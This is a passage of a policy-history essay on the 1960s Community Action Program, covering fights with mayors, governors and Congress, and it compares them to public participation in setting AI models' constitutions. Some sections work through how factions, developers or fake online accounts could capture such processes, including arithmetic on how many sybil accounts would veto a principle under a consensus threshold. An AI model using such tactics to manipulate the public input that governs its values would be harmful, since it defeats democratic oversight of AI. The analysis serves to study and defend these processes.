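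People who already have power can also use the charge of capture to their advantage. For *The Paradox of Community Power*, Levine spent four years studying redevelopment politics in Boston. He found that poor residents gained status by speaking for "the community", but that officials exploited the lack of a fixed definition of who belonged to it. Officials could praise the community in the abstract while keeping the decisions for themselves. An AI developer could do the same by treating any organized critic as a faction and the unorganized public, which could not contradict the developer, as the true community.

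### A simulation with 1,000 citizens

An AI constitution creates fewer jobs than a CAA did, although a community that paid for testing or for its own adapted model would have some contracts to award. Factions would mainly compete for influence over the model's answers. For example, a company that sells dietary supplements would benefit from a principle that made a model less willing to question health claims. Such a company already has money and staff, so it would not need patronage to build an organization.

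Beltoft and colleagues used a computer simulation to test how well their proposed process for revising a national model's constitution would withstand bad actors. It has 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, with 25 developers and 25 citizens drawn by lot. The same committee sits for 100 rounds, and every developer is honest. Each round works as follows:

1. Two percent of the citizens, or 20 people, each propose a provision. Honest citizens propose a harmful one by mistake 5 percent of the time. Bad actors who are attempting capture do so 90 percent of the time.
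2. Five percent of the citizens review existing provisions and can claim that the public genuinely disagrees about one. Bad actors who want to flood the process dispute every provision they review.
3. The committee handles up to 20 proposals and disputes in order of arrival. An honest member judges correctly whether a proposal is harmful 85 percent of the time, while a bad one votes for a harmful proposal 95 percent of the time. A proposal passes if at least half the committee supports it.

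The researchers counted a run as a success if at least 90 percent of the provisions in the final constitution were harmless. They ran each setting 30 times and looked for the largest share of bad actors at which at least 95 percent of runs succeeded. The process met that standard with up to 55 percent bad actors when all of them attempted capture, 65 percent when half attempted capture and half flooded the process, and 80 percent when all of them flooded it.

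Flooding did harm by delaying the committee's work. Averaged over all shares of bad actors, it left 2,737 items waiting at the end of a run, compared with 444 under capture, and only 40 percent of harmless proposals entered the constitution. If every citizen flooded the process, the committee would receive up to 50 disputes and 20 proposals each round but could handle only 20 items. Even with no bad actors, the committee was too slow to keep up and finished with an average backlog of 465 items.

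The process can fail badly just above the 55 percent figure. When 60 percent of the public were bad actors attempting capture, 98 percent of the provisions were harmless in the typical run, but more than a quarter of the runs failed. One reason is chance in the committee lottery, which would give bad actors 18 or more of the 25 citizen seats about 15 percent of the time. At the simulation's voting rates, that many seats would let through enough harmful provisions to fail the test, and the same members would stay for all 100 rounds.

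The result also depended heavily on how many seats the developers held. The next table covers only populations with at least 75 percent bad actors, divided between capture and flooding.

| Developers' share of committee seats | Median share of provisions that were harmless |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A quarter | 0% |
| Half | 58% |
| Three-quarters | 100% |
| All | 100% |

With three-quarters of the seats, honest developers could always outvote the public, whether it was hostile or well-meaning. Beltoft and colleagues accept that this protection reduces citizens' real power. On Arnstein's ladder, the citizens would be at placation, the rung where she placed the poor members of many CAA boards.

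### What an organized 2 percent could do

The simulation leaves out the kind of organizing that mattered in the 1960s. Its bad actors do not coordinate, and they are chosen for the committee only by lot. A small group running a slate of candidates could win many more seats in an election than it would get by lot.

Take a public of 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 belong to an organization that wants a harmful provision. The public elects the 25 citizen members, each voter can vote for 25 candidates, and turnout is 3 percent, within the range of Philadelphia's elections. If all 2,000 members vote, they make up two-thirds of the 3,000 voters and can fill every citizen seat. The other 25 seats belong to honest developers, who mistakenly support a harmful provision 15 percent of the time. At the simulation's voting rates, the expected number of votes for the provision is:

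25 × 0.95 + 25 × 0.15 = 27.5

The harmful proposal needs 25 votes to pass, and chance variation would defeat it less than one time in ten. The same committee would also block most good provisions. Its 25 bad members support a harmless proposal only 5 percent of the time, and the other 25 members support it 85 percent of the time, so it could expect 25 × 0.05 + 25 × 0.85 = 22.5 votes and would usually fail.

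Now suppose that a lottery fills the citizen seats from the same 100,000 people, and that everyone it selects agrees to serve. On average, the organization gets 2 percent of 25 seats, or half a seat. The harmful provision can expect:

0.5 × 0.95 + 24.5 × 0.15 + 25 × 0.15 = 7.9

With about 8 votes out of 50, the organization has almost no chance of winning under the lottery. Its views and size are the same as they were in the election, which it won because nearly everyone else stayed home. The lottery removes that advantage.

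This example covers only the committee's vote, not who writes the proposals, how a grader model interprets the approved text or whether the developer trains on it. The lottery would also protect the public less if the organization's members were much more willing than other people to accept an invitation.

Both the example and the simulation also assume that developers are benign. Suppose a provision would harm the public but make money for the developer, and the developer's 25 representatives vote for it at the bad actors' rate of 95 percent. Even if all 25 citizens are honest, the expected number of votes in favor is again 27.5, and the provision passes. A faction that already has half the seats does not need to win an election, just as Powell did not need one to take over HARYOU.

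It would also be hard to agree on who the bad actors are. In the simulation, every provision has a hidden label marking it as harmful or harmless. A real committee would have no such label for a rule on abortion, policing or religion, where each side might sincerely regard the other's proposal as harmful. The 55 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how the process would handle an honest but bitter disagreement.

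### Fake participants

To capture a CAA election, a faction needed real supporters who lived in the area and went to a polling place. An online consultation is easier to capture, because one person may control many accounts and use a language model to give each a different voice. Screening for confused or irrelevant answers, as the organizers did for Collective Constitutional AI, may not help, because a language model can write clear, relevant statements more reliably than some of the people screened out.

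The voting rule determines how many fake accounts an attacker needs. In the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, a statement needed a group-aware consensus score of at least 0.723. Suppose that everyone voted on a statement and 90 percent of each group supported it, for a score of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If an attacker had added 47 accounts that all voted against the statement, and the software had placed them all in the smaller group of 386 people, agreement in that group would have fallen to about 80 percent. The score would then have dropped to 0.722, just low enough to exclude the statement. The fake accounts would have made up about 4 percent of all participants.

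Inserting an unpopular principle would have been much harder. If only 10 percent of each group supported it, an attacker would have needed roughly 5,500 fake accounts, spread across both groups, to lift it over the cutoff. That is five times the number of real participants, and so many new accounts would probably have changed how the software formed the groups. Requiring agreement across groups therefore guards well against harmful additions but makes popular protections easy to veto. A company that wanted a model to stay silent about its products might only need to veto a particular protection.

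The recruited panel gave Anthropic some protection, because an attacker would first have had to get the accounts past the survey company. But paid panels also attract people who want only the fee. If they use a language model to answer quickly, they can unintentionally distort the result, since their answers may reflect that model's views more than the public's.

Fake accounts could undermine an election more easily than a lottery. In the example with 3,000 real voters, an attacker with no genuine supporters would need only 3,001 fake accounts to outvote them. If a lottery selected the 25 citizen members from the same list of accounts, the attacker would need about 22 of those seats to give a harmful provision an expected 25 votes. That would take roughly 700,000 fake accounts alongside the 100,000 real ones. If the committee met in person, the attacker would also need someone to appear for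 each fake account selected.

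## Opposition from mayors and governors

Mayors wanted antipoverty money, but many fought the community action agencies (CAAs) that received it. A CAA could hire people, open a neighborhood center and call a public meeting about the city's garbage collection with a federal grant that the mayor had not approved. Its board also claimed to speak for people who voted in mayoral elections.

### Why a mayor would fight a federal grant

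James Gaither, who handled the War on Poverty for the White House, thought the mayors complained simply because they did not control the grants. In *Interview V*, an oral history, Gaither (1980) added that the program easily attracted bad publicity. Few newspapers cared if a former convict committed another robbery, but if he was working for a community action agency at the time, it became a political story. The mayor could share the blame, even though he could not dismiss the program's director.

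Frost thought the mayors of the large cities, mostly Democrats, also feared that the poor would organize into a political force of their own. Party organizations that won votes by finding people jobs had good reason to worry about a second employer in the same neighborhoods.

Philadelphia's Mayor Tate was among the first to find out that federal money now came with conditions. In 1964 he appointed a task force of 13 people, 11 of them city officials, and asked for $13 million. The Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO) told him that city officials could make up no more than a third of his board. He appealed to his political contacts in Washington, but a month before the 1964 election he still had no money. The city then set up a board of 30, with 12 representatives of the poor and only five mayoral appointees. William Haddad, OEO's first inspector general, later described the episode in *Harper's*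 magazine, and OEO drew on his account. Haddad thought Tate was guilty only of "doing business as usual", since nobody had told the mayor the rules had changed. Tate later regained much of his influence through patronage.

The mayors also had a serious democratic argument. A whole city had elected them, while a representative of the poor might have won a seat with a few hundred votes. But poor people were a minority of most electorates, and in much of the South officials had kept Black residents from voting at all, so a mayor could win an election without doing anything for the neighborhoods that a CAA served.

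### Chicago

Mayor Richard Daley secured his control over the program in Chicago before it existed. In April 1964 he told a House committee that he would be satisfied if Chicago could coordinate the new program as it did its existing ones, which the city controlled directly or indirectly. Representative Peter Frelinghuysen objected that the bill would not allow this. According to the Office of Economic Opportunity, Daley answered, "As far as we are concerned, Congressman, that is what it does." The next month Adam Yarmolinsky, Shriver's deputy, assured one of Daley's aides that federal officials would deal only with the mayor's committee in Chicago and would bypass a city government only where a community had no coordinated effort.

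Johnson had the same preference. Two weeks before he signed the Act, he told his aide Bill Moyers by telephone that he was "against subsidizing any private organization" and would much rather have Daley run community action than the Urban League, a civil rights organization (*Lyndon Johnson and Bill Moyers on 7 August 1964*, Presidential Recordings Digital Edition).

By the end of 1965 Chicago had received $21 million. Time's *Cities* reported that city hall had a safe majority on the city's 75-member antipoverty committee, which Mayor Daley chaired. The Woodlawn Organization, a South Side neighborhood group, picketed the committee's anniversary banquet because Daley had excluded it. Earlier that year the group had published an eleven-page "black paper" that called the program a "war against the poor". Daley saw nothing wrong with politicians running the program as long as they did their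 jobs properly.

Mayor Daley was criticized despite his control of the local program, and he resented it. On December 24, 1965, he telephoned President Johnson and urged him to make jobs the core of the antipoverty effort. According to the Miller Center's *Mayor Daley on the Community Action Program*, he also vigorously objected during the call to letting the poor control the local programs.

According to Frost, the administration was tolerant because it would not risk angering mayors who regularly delivered the Democratic vote. That fits Chicago, but OEO turned Tate away with nothing, and he was also a Democratic big-city mayor. Daley may have fared better because he had obtained a promise before OEO opened. Chicago got its money early and had no long fight over its board, but the tradeoff was that its poor residents had almost no influence on decisions, as Peterson found when he studied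 the city.

### Syracuse

In Syracuse, New York, federal money paid for the kind of organizing that Daley had excluded. OEO funded a Syracuse University project that trained people to organize poor residents, including public housing tenants. The Harvard Political Review's *Why You've Never Heard of Community Action* reports that residents demanded better garbage collection and protection from unjust evictions, and marched against Mayor William Walsh, a Republican.

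Walsh was running for re-election in 1965. Time reported that the project spent federal funds transporting hecklers to disrupt his campaign and bailing demonstrators out of jail. Walsh accused it of promoting "class warfare". Shriver canceled the project late that year, and in December Syracuse activists took their protest to Johnson's ranch in Texas.

Walsh had a better case against the hecklers than against the marches. Any tenant may complain to the mayor about garbage, even if a federal trainer showed her how to organize the complaint. Using public money to disrupt a candidate's campaign is harder to defend, because it puts the government on one side of an election. OEO could have banned spending on campaigns and kept the training, but it ended the whole project.

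The project was easy to end because it had so little local support. The organizers could begin work over Walsh's objections because OEO did not need the city's consent, but no local official had a stake in saving the project.

### Newark

Newark's agency, the United Community Corporation, had much stronger local roots. It was a private nonprofit, and residents elected area boards in their own neighborhoods. Mayor Hugh Addonizio resisted it and warned it against "empire building". According to Time, the agency's president, Rutgers law school dean Willard Heckel, vowed that it "would alter the power structure of the city." Addonizio could reasonably take that as a threat to his own power, since Heckel was promising to change who ran the city rather than to provide a service such as a job center.

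A coalition later took control of the agency. In July 1967, Newark had one of the worst riots of the decade. Opponents accused a member of the agency's board of urging a crowd to arm itself. OEO asked the agency to dismiss him, but the agency refused. *Beyond the City* (Torstensson, 2013) quotes a statement in which he said that blood would have to flow "like water" before Black people became accepted citizens. OEO put the agency under supervision.

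The board's refusal showed that it was independent enough to defy both the mayor and OEO, which funded it. But OEO still controlled the grant, and the board's defense of one member gave federal officials a reason to use that control. The alleged remark gave Addonizio's side a story that members of Congress could repeat without knowing anything else about the local agency's work, though it does not show that the agency caused the riot.

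### The mayors' campaign of 1965

The local disputes became national in June 1965, when Sam Yorty of Los Angeles and John Shelley of San Francisco introduced a resolution against OEO at the annual meeting of the U.S. Conference of Mayors. The resolution objected to OEO's *Community Action Workbook*, which suggested hiring organizers for the poor, and accused the agency of "fostering class struggle". The conference did not vote on it, but its executive committee set up a group to take the complaints to Vice President Hubert Humphrey.

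Johnson had already made Humphrey his link to local governments that March. Humphrey told a meeting of mayors in May that he planned a series of such conferences (*Remarks of Vice President Hubert H. Humphrey*, 1965). He now met repeatedly with the mayors, Shriver and other OEO officials. He assured the mayors of an important role but insisted that the law required participation by the poor. In a July speech in Detroit, he promised that even more of the money would go through CAAs, which meant fewer grants to separate groups unknown to the mayors.

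Los Angeles was a test of that compromise. OEO had granted about $17 million to individual agencies in the city but withheld some $22 million from the umbrella agency that Yorty favored. After the Watts riot in August, Yorty said OEO's "reckless effort" to incite the poor had helped cause it. Shriver called this untrue and said Los Angeles was the only major city without an acceptable antipoverty organization. LeRoy Collins, a Commerce Department official whom the administration had sent to the city, arranged a settlement within a week. Yorty accepted representatives of poor areas but kept them to a fifth of the new board, seven of 35 members according to Time.

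The White House was inconsistent about how much the poor should participate. The *New York Times* reported that the Budget Bureau wanted OEO to use the poor mainly to carry out programs and less to plan them. Shriver replied that nobody in the administration had ordered any change and that nine-tenths of CAA boards included residents of the areas they served. But a senior poverty official told Frost that there were local political problems "that you have to live with". Frost concluded that OEO no longer tried to enforce participation strictly.

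Johnson was harsher in private than his vice president. In a recorded conversation with Senator Richard Russell, he called community action "a wasteful thing" and "a dangerous thing, too", and suggested cutting it, according to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition. But he did not abolish it. Gaither believed that the antipoverty program would not have survived without Johnson's support, even though it probably brought him more political trouble than anything except the Vietnam War. Johnson's staff protected community action partly by describing the local work in presidential messages without using the label, which sounded violent to many people.

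The riots also gave Johnson a reason to keep funding the program. In June 1966 he asked his budget director, Charles Schultze, where he could cut spending, and wondered whether cutting the poverty program would bring riots in every city. For that reason, Schultze advised against cutting the summer programs. Torstensson quotes the exchange from a recording. Yorty used the unrest to attack the program, while the White House feared what might happen without it.

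That same month the mayors changed their position. At a meeting in Dallas, they called on Johnson and Congress to expand community action through local umbrella agencies, whose boards would include people affected by the programs and representatives of local government and civic groups. John Lindsay, the mayor of New York, told a Senate subcommittee that the earlier doubts had given way to clear endorsement. By then the mayors had obtained much of what they had asked for in 1965, so they were supporting a program in which city hall had a secure place.

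### The governors' veto

Governors could formally veto CAP grants, a power mayors lacked. In 1965 they fought to keep it, although the Office of Economic Opportunity counted only five vetoes that year. In May a House subcommittee voted tentatively to repeal the veto over community action and the Neighborhood Youth Corps, a jobs program for young people. Most governors, from both parties, objected, and Congress settled on a compromise.

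The U.S. Congress's *Economic Opportunity Amendments of 1965* (1965) still let a governor disapprove a plan, but the OEO director could fund it anyway if, on reconsideration, he found it "fully consistent" with the Act and likely to further its purposes. Congress kept the absolute veto for the Job Corps and VISTA. Other private groups in a community with an existing CAA could still seek grants, but OEO had to tell the governor and the CAA within five days of an application.

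Shriver told the governors that the veto was largely symbolic, and this seems to be supported by OEO's count of only 28 vetoes by September 1967. Governor Ronald Reagan of California said he had vetoed seven projects within several months, which would be a quarter of the total. California had still approved 99.3 percent of its grants, worth $288 million, more than any other state received.

The number of vetoes understates governors' influence, because OEO officials who expected a veto could change the applicant or the board before the grant reached the governor. Governor William Scranton of Pennsylvania told Shriver that his real concern was the state's role in starting or answering local proposals. The veto gave OEO a reason to consult him. The Act had also offered each state money for a small office to advise communities, but many of these offices complained that OEO ignored them, and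 Indiana's governor closed his.

OEO also had a veto, since it could refuse funding. The program's conflicts were especially sharp in Louisiana and Alabama, according to *Washington Post* reports from March 1965 that Torstensson cites, because racial discrimination made the fight over local control worse. In Louisiana, OEO refused to fund Governor John McKeithen's appointees. This protected Black residents from a state government that had long excluded them, but it also meant that an unelected federal official had overruled the state's elected governor. McKeithen's election was a weaker argument for deferring to him than it would usually be, because so many of the people the program served had been unable to vote in it.

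### The Child Development Group of Mississippi

The longest struggle between a community group and state politicians was over preschools in Mississippi. Parents in 80 communities founded the Child Development Group of Mississippi (CDGM) in 1965 to run Head Start centers. The NET Journal television documentary *Head Start in Mississippi* put CDGM's first grant at about $1.5 million. William Phillips, who worked on OEO's relations with Congress, said in an oral history that OEO sent the money through Mary Holmes Junior College, a small, mostly Black institution, because a governor could not veto a grant to a college (Phillips 1980, *Interview II*).

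The group gave Black families preschool places, as well as jobs that local white employers did not control. Roxie Meredith had lost her job in a school cafeteria in 1962, after her son James desegregated the University of Mississippi. She found no steady work until CDGM hired her as a cook, according to the Presbyterian Historical Society's *Head Start and Civil Rights*. Members of the Ku Klux Klan vandalized the centers and harassed the staff. Senator John Stennis did more lasting damage by accusing the group of misspending money and serving as a front for Black militancy.

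Senator Stennis could still threaten CDGM's funding after it avoided the governor's veto, because he sat on the committee that approved OEO's budget. The committee's investigators concentrated on Mississippi, and OEO delayed renewing the grant several times. Teachers then took busloads of small children to Congress with their toys and artwork, and OEO eventually gave the group half of what it had requested. Brown University's *Mississippi Freedom Movement* partly credits the demonstration for that decision.

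OEO was less willing to continue funding CDGM in the summer of 1966, when Congress was considering OEO's legislation. In August, Phillips took leave and drove around Mississippi to look for a group to replace CDGM. He did not tell Shriver, so that Shriver would not be responsible if the plan failed. He met a newspaper publisher, the president of a chemical company, a state senator and Aaron Henry, the Black leader of the state's NAACP. They agreed to run Head Start if OEO dropped CDGM, and soon formed Mississippi Action for Progress (MAP). Shriver announced that MAP would take over. CDGM's supporters accused OEO of selling out to the white establishment.

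OEO justified the decision on financial grounds. A statement in the Margaret Walker Center's collection, *Page 446 of a report on supplemental appropriations* (1966), cited discrepancies in CDGM's finances and procedures and said the group could regain funding if it changed them. Phillips, who had read the inspection reports, thought some of the allegations were true. Investigators had found records of large food purchases without receipts, for instance. But he also thought a determined investigator could find something to criticize in nearly any program, and he recalled that he and his colleagues were extremely concerned about how many votes in Congress they would lose over the controversy. Bad accounts may have justified closer supervision, but they do not explain why a member of OEO's congressional staff was secretly looking for new management.

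The governor influenced the outcome without vetoing anything. By then OEO could override a veto, but Phillips still valued MAP's contacts in the governor's office because they made a veto less likely. When the state delayed MAP's charter of incorporation, Phillips had to telephone the governor to get it. OEO's power to override the governor was of limited use because it would still need his cooperation afterward.

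Children kept their preschools, and Head Start survived in a form that the state's politicians could accept. Phillips considered MAP one of the most successful Head Start programs in the country, but he had recruited its founders and was not a neutral judge. Even if he was right about the classes, the parents who had built the program lost control of most of it.

### Alinsky's opposite charge

The Chicago organizer Saul Alinsky criticized the War on Poverty for weakening protest, which mayors complained it was funding. In a 1965 article, he called it "political pornography". He argued that city halls would use the money as patronage, that professional welfare agencies would take much of the rest, and that jobs and grants would quiet independent leaders who might have fought for more.

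Chicago fits Alinsky's argument that federal money makes community groups docile. Daley controlled the money and the board, while residents got services and seats without much power. Philadelphia's elected council members also had jobs to lose if they opposed the mayor, and San Francisco's militants lost influence after they went to work in the agencies. But federal money did not make CDGM docile, or Stennis would not have needed to attack it. Alinsky also advised the Syracuse project, which was a large part of what Walsh and Daley complained about.

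The Woodlawn Organization, which Alinsky had helped to found, fits his argument less well. It denounced the program in 1965 but later took money from the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO) for a project of its own. OEO described that project as highly and consistently controversial, so the grant did not prevent conflict, but OEO could now hurt the organization by withdrawing the money.

The two complaints can both be true. Grants controlled by city hall could weaken protest, while grants that bypassed city hall could fund protest until politicians had the money withdrawn. In both cases, the group receiving the grant depended on a funder with other interests to protect.

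### How common the conflicts were

Most CAAs did not fight their city governments. In LaRochelle's sample, only about one in eight agencies mainly organized the poor against local institutions. The Time article that described the battles in Newark and Syracuse also said that politicians and the poor had worked together successfully in Detroit, Cincinnati, Pittsburgh and Atlanta. The Green Amendment later let local officials take over private CAAs, but they moved to do so in fewer than a tenth of cases, according to the Office of Economic Opportunity.

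The best-known research made conflict look more typical than it was. Torstensson notes that one influential book on the program studied only the country's five largest cities, and that another included no rural agency among its twelve detailed case studies. Only about 39 percent of the poor lived in metropolitan areas and major cities. In a rural county with few services, an agency could be useful without taking anything away from an official.

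Some agencies, though, avoided conflict because they had given up the disputed power or had never tried to use it. Chicago, for example, would count as cooperative by most measures. A mayor also had no reason to take over an agency that already did what he wanted, so we cannot tell from the low number of takeovers whether mayors were satisfied partners or had won the dispute over control. There is good evidence that open conflict was rare, but much less evidence about how often poor residents got their way when they disagreed with city hall.

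### Who would stand in city hall's place for AI

If communities could set the values of AI models, opposition might come from the developer, its business customers or a government. Each could block a public decision, by different means:

| Opponent | How it could block the decision | Closest parallel in the 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Refuse to train on it, or train on it badly | OEO, which could end a grant |
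| Business customer | Override it in its own product, or buy from a competitor | Employers who kept workers out of a program |
| Government | Forbid it by law, or make contracts depend on changing it | Mayors, governors and Senator Stennis |

An AI developer's position is closer to OEO's than to city hall's. Like city hall, the developer now makes the decisions that the public would take over, but it is unelected and would itself be handing over the power. OEO created independent boards and then had to decide how much trouble it would accept on their behalf. A developer might sincerely support a public panel until the panel made a decision that threatened the developer's revenue.

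An AI developer's business customers could also obstruct rules that communities set. In King Ferry, New York, the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO) funded a program for migrant farmworkers, but the farmers who employed them would not let them attend during any hours when they could be picking beans. The farmers also blocked a plan to give the workers one good meal a day. OEO listed the program among its failures. The farmers had no seat on a board, but they could obstruct the program because they controlled the workers' time. A property company that used a housing chatbot could have similar power over a rule its tenants had won. If the rule required the chatbot to explain how to withhold rent lawfully, the company could instruct it to discuss only repairs and opening hours, or switch to another developer's model. If customers could not turn the rule off, the company could not restrict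 the chatbot in this way, but it could still switch models.

Governments resemble the mayors most closely, because they have their own voters and can claim to represent the same people as the panel. They have already pressured developers over their models' values. On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It told federal agencies to buy only language models that were ideologically neutral and that answered truthfully when users asked for facts or analysis. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it excluded, and included the concept of systemic racism under that heading.

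The order applied only to federal purchases, and it said that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. It also let companies meet the neutrality requirement partly through openness, such as disclosing a model's instructions or specification, so a published constitution might be an advantage. But if a public panel voted for a model to mention systemic racism when users asked about the history of housing, a federal buyer could treat that rule as ideological. The developer would then have to keep the rule, make a separate version for the government, or change the model for everyone. The third option might be the cheapest, and people outside the company might not know that the panel had been overruled.

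OEO had used the same method to expand participation when it withheld money from Tate until he gave the poor more seats. Conditions on public money can expand or restrict participation, depending on who sets them.

A sharper dispute began in February 2026, when the US Defense Department insisted that Anthropic allow it to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department moved to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said kept limits on the same two uses. Anthropic sued, and that spring two courts ruled differently on whether to suspend the government's measures during the litigation.

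This dispute was mainly about what a contract allowed, and only partly about what Anthropic had trained its models to value, but it shows what a government can do to a developer whose limits it dislikes. Anthropic had lawyers and other customers, and it chose to resist. A public panel would have had to rely on the company to resist on its behalf. If the panel had set the two limits, Anthropic could have argued that it was carrying out a public decision, but it would have faced the same financial loss for limits it had not written and might not have wanted.

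China's government can impose values on AI models by law, without using its purchasing power. Its 2023 rules require providers of generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese community could not lawfully vote for a public service that contradicted them. If a community abroad adapts an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, the model may still carry some effects of those rules from its original training.

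No community yet has the power to set a major model's values, so none of these cases involved a government overruling one. But they do show that governments are willing and able to influence models' values. The opposition would probably be more concentrated than it was in the 1960s. Addonizio could fight only Newark's agency, and a deal with Yorty affected only Los Angeles, but a national government that changes one widely used model changes it for people in many places, who may include foreigners with no vote in that government's elections.

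The Mississippi case is the closest guide to what a developer might do under such pressure. OEO cited problems with CDGM's accounts, without saying it had given in to the state's politicians, then found a more acceptable group and kept the service running. A developer could likewise find a technical fault in a panel's process and recruit a more moderate panel, while users noticed little change in the product. CDGM at least had accounts, however incomplete, that outsiders could inspect, and enough supporters to fill buses. An AI panel would need some equivalent of both before its first serious dispute, because it would probably be too late to look for allies once the funder had chosen a replacement.

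## How the federal government took power back

When Congress turned against community action, it left "maximum feasible participation" in the law. In 1966 it began to decide more of how local agencies spent their money and set a rule for board seats. In 1967 it let local governments choose which organization would serve as the local agency. President Nixon later tried and failed to close the federal office that ran the program, and President Reagan eventually closed it, but about a thousand community action agencies (CAAs) still exist.

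### Money reserved for national programs

A board could keep all its seats and still lose power if Washington decided in advance what its grant would pay for. The Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO) had promoted its own national programs from the start. INCAA's *History of the Community Service Block Grant*, a short account from Indiana's association of CAAs, says that mayors and other politicians who felt threatened by the agencies then persuaded Congress to reserve new money for such programs. Head Start, the preschool program, was much the largest. Its official budget history gives the figures for 1965 and 1967 in this table:

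| Fiscal year | Head Start | Community action as a whole | Head Start's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | $96 million | $300 million (appropriation) | 32% |
| 1966 | $194 million | $652.7 million (federal funds) | 30% |
| 1967 | $349 million | $846 million (ceiling) | 41% |

The totals measure slightly different things, so the shares are approximate. If OEO spent less than the 1967 ceiling, Head Start's true share that year was above 41 percent.

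Head Start's growth explains only part of the loss of local discretion. Without Head Start, community action funding was about $459 million in 1966 and up to $497 million in 1967. Yet Sargent Shriver, OEO's director, complained that the 1966 law left $66 million less for community action than communities had spent that year, and $166 million less than the minimum in his budget request. *A Mission Without Precedent* (LaRochelle, 2023) quotes the complaint and attributes the shortfall to both budget cuts and reserved funds. Other national programs, such as legal aid and health centers, competed for the money that Head Start left. Shriver was arguing for a bigger budget and had reason to make the loss sound large, but it is clear that the program could grow while the part that communities controlled shrank.

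Many parents would have chosen Head Start anyway, and the money reserved for it still paid for classrooms. But a board could no longer move that money if it thought its neighborhood needed, for example, a credit union more than a second preschool.

Adam Clayton Powell, who had taken control of Harlem's agency and chaired the House committee responsible for the program, unexpectedly opposed the bill that reserved these funds. In August 1966 he accused Shriver of favoring agencies that handed out patronage and called for his resignation. He also held up the bill, partly because OEO, which was supposed to protect local boards, wanted to give mayors a veto over local projects. LaRochelle finds Powell's motives hard to establish, since his committee was also moving to strip him of his chairmanship. The delay left OEO unsure for months how much money it would have.

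### The 1966 rule on seats and the Green Amendment

The same 1966 law required that representatives of the poor make up at least a third of every CAA's board, a share the original Act had left open. Representative Albert Quie, a Minnesota Republican, had proposed the rule. It helped poor residents in cities where officials had given them only a few seats, but it gave officials a lower figure to aim for in cities where the poor already held more than a third.

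Congress returned to the subject in 1967, after the riots in Newark and Detroit. In polls taken after that summer, 71 percent of white respondents said the riots had been organized. Shriver said that in almost all of 1,050 communities, the local agency had calmed people and helped them find work. According to LaRochelle, he persuaded few members of Congress.

Edith Green, an Oregon Democrat, argued that Congress had never meant to create a structure of government to rival the elected one. At hearings in August she objected to giving federal money to people outside government who worked for "changing the political structure and changing the democratic process". She meant agencies that tried to overturn the decisions of mayors and councils elected by a majority.

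The history of the 1964 Act partly supports her, since its drafters denied wanting to bypass mayors. But the Act let private groups receive grants directly, so members of Congress who read the bill could see that mayors would not control every grant. Her appeal to majority rule, like the mayors', was also weak where Black residents could not vote.

Her amendment let a state, city or county either run the CAA itself or designate another public body or a private nonprofit to run it. OEO could turn to a different organization if that government declined to act or failed to produce an acceptable plan. In practice, a private agency that had dealt directly with Washington now needed the approval of the local government it might want to criticize.

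The amendment also set out the whole board, which could have no more than 51 members:

- Public officials or their representatives filled a third of the seats, unless too few officials were available.
- Representatives of the poor, whom residents chose by a democratic procedure, filled at least a third.
- Business, labor, religious, welfare and other private groups supplied the rest.

A local government that took over the agency still had to work through a board of this kind, so a mayor could not simply replace the board with a city department.

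Critics called this the "bosses and boll weevil" amendment, after the big-city bosses and conservative southern Democrats who stood to gain from it. The Johnson administration criticized it in public. But LaRochelle found that the staff who handled relations with Congress privately supported the amendment, which gave mayors more power, because they expected Congress to dismantle the entire program otherwise.

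### How much the boards changed

The first results were much milder than either side had predicted. After local governments made their choice, only 20 of the 972 agencies, about 2 percent, changed. Almost all of these were in places where the agency and city hall were already in open conflict.

The research firm of Daniel Yankelovich studied 53 boards and found a modest shift in seats:

| Group | Share before | Share after | Seats on a board of 30, before and after |
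|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives of the poor | Nearly 40% | 37% | 12 and 11 |
| Public officials | 25% | 33% | 7 or 8 and 10 |
| Private groups | About 35% | 30% | 10 or 11 and 9 |

The first two rows are Yankelovich's figures, and the third is the remainder. Officials gained more seats from private groups than from the poor. On a board of 30, representatives of the poor who voted together would have needed four allies for a majority before the amendment and five afterward. On average, the poor's representatives still held more seats than the legal minimum.

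An average over 53 boards can hide a large loss in a few cities, and it does not measure how board members voted. If charities and churches had usually sided with the poor, replacing them with officials could have changed more decisions than the small fall in the poor's own share of seats suggests.

Some critics argued that the amendment worked mainly as a threat, making agency directors careful because they knew the city council could designate another agency to replace theirs. The low number of takeovers does not refute this, because a successful threat would also produce few takeovers.

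A rough calculation shows why a combative director might have worried. In LaRochelle's earlier sample, about 12 percent of agencies mainly organized the poor against local institutions, a share that would equal about 117 of the 972 agencies. If all 20 changes occurred in that group, its members faced a risk of about one in six, while the other 855 faced almost none. The changes surely did not all fall in that group, but a one-in-six chance of losing the agency is enough to make most people hesitate to organize a rent strike.

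The threat is a poor explanation for caution elsewhere. Most rural agencies had not been fighting officials. In the cities, other pressures came earlier. OEO had closed the Syracuse organizing project in 1965 and replaced Mississippi's preschool group in 1966, and it had stopped enforcing participation strictly after the mayors' campaign. A researcher would need to compare what the same boards proposed and rejected before and after 1967 to separate the amendment's effect from that of these earlier pressures. The Yankelovich figures on seats do not show this. The claim is plausible for the hundred or so agencies in conflict with city hall, but little evidence supports extending it to the other 850.

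### Nixon's attempt to close OEO

Richard Nixon had promised in his 1968 campaign to dismantle OEO, but he began by moving its programs to other departments. Under OEO's new director, Donald Rumsfeld, the administration set out to transfer Head Start to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare and the Job Corps to the Department of Labor. When Congress passed a bill in 1971 to stop such transfers, Nixon vetoed it. Each transfer left OEO with fewer allies, since parents who valued Head Start no longer had to defend the agency that had created it.

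In January 1973 Nixon asked Congress for a budget without money for community action. Cities and states could keep their CAAs if they paid for them with other funds, including federal money they could spend as they wished. Nixon made Howard Phillips acting director of OEO. Phillips, a conservative activist, considered it a "Marxist notion" to treat the poor as a class apart. He immediately told the CAAs to start closing, although Congress had not yet voted on the budget.

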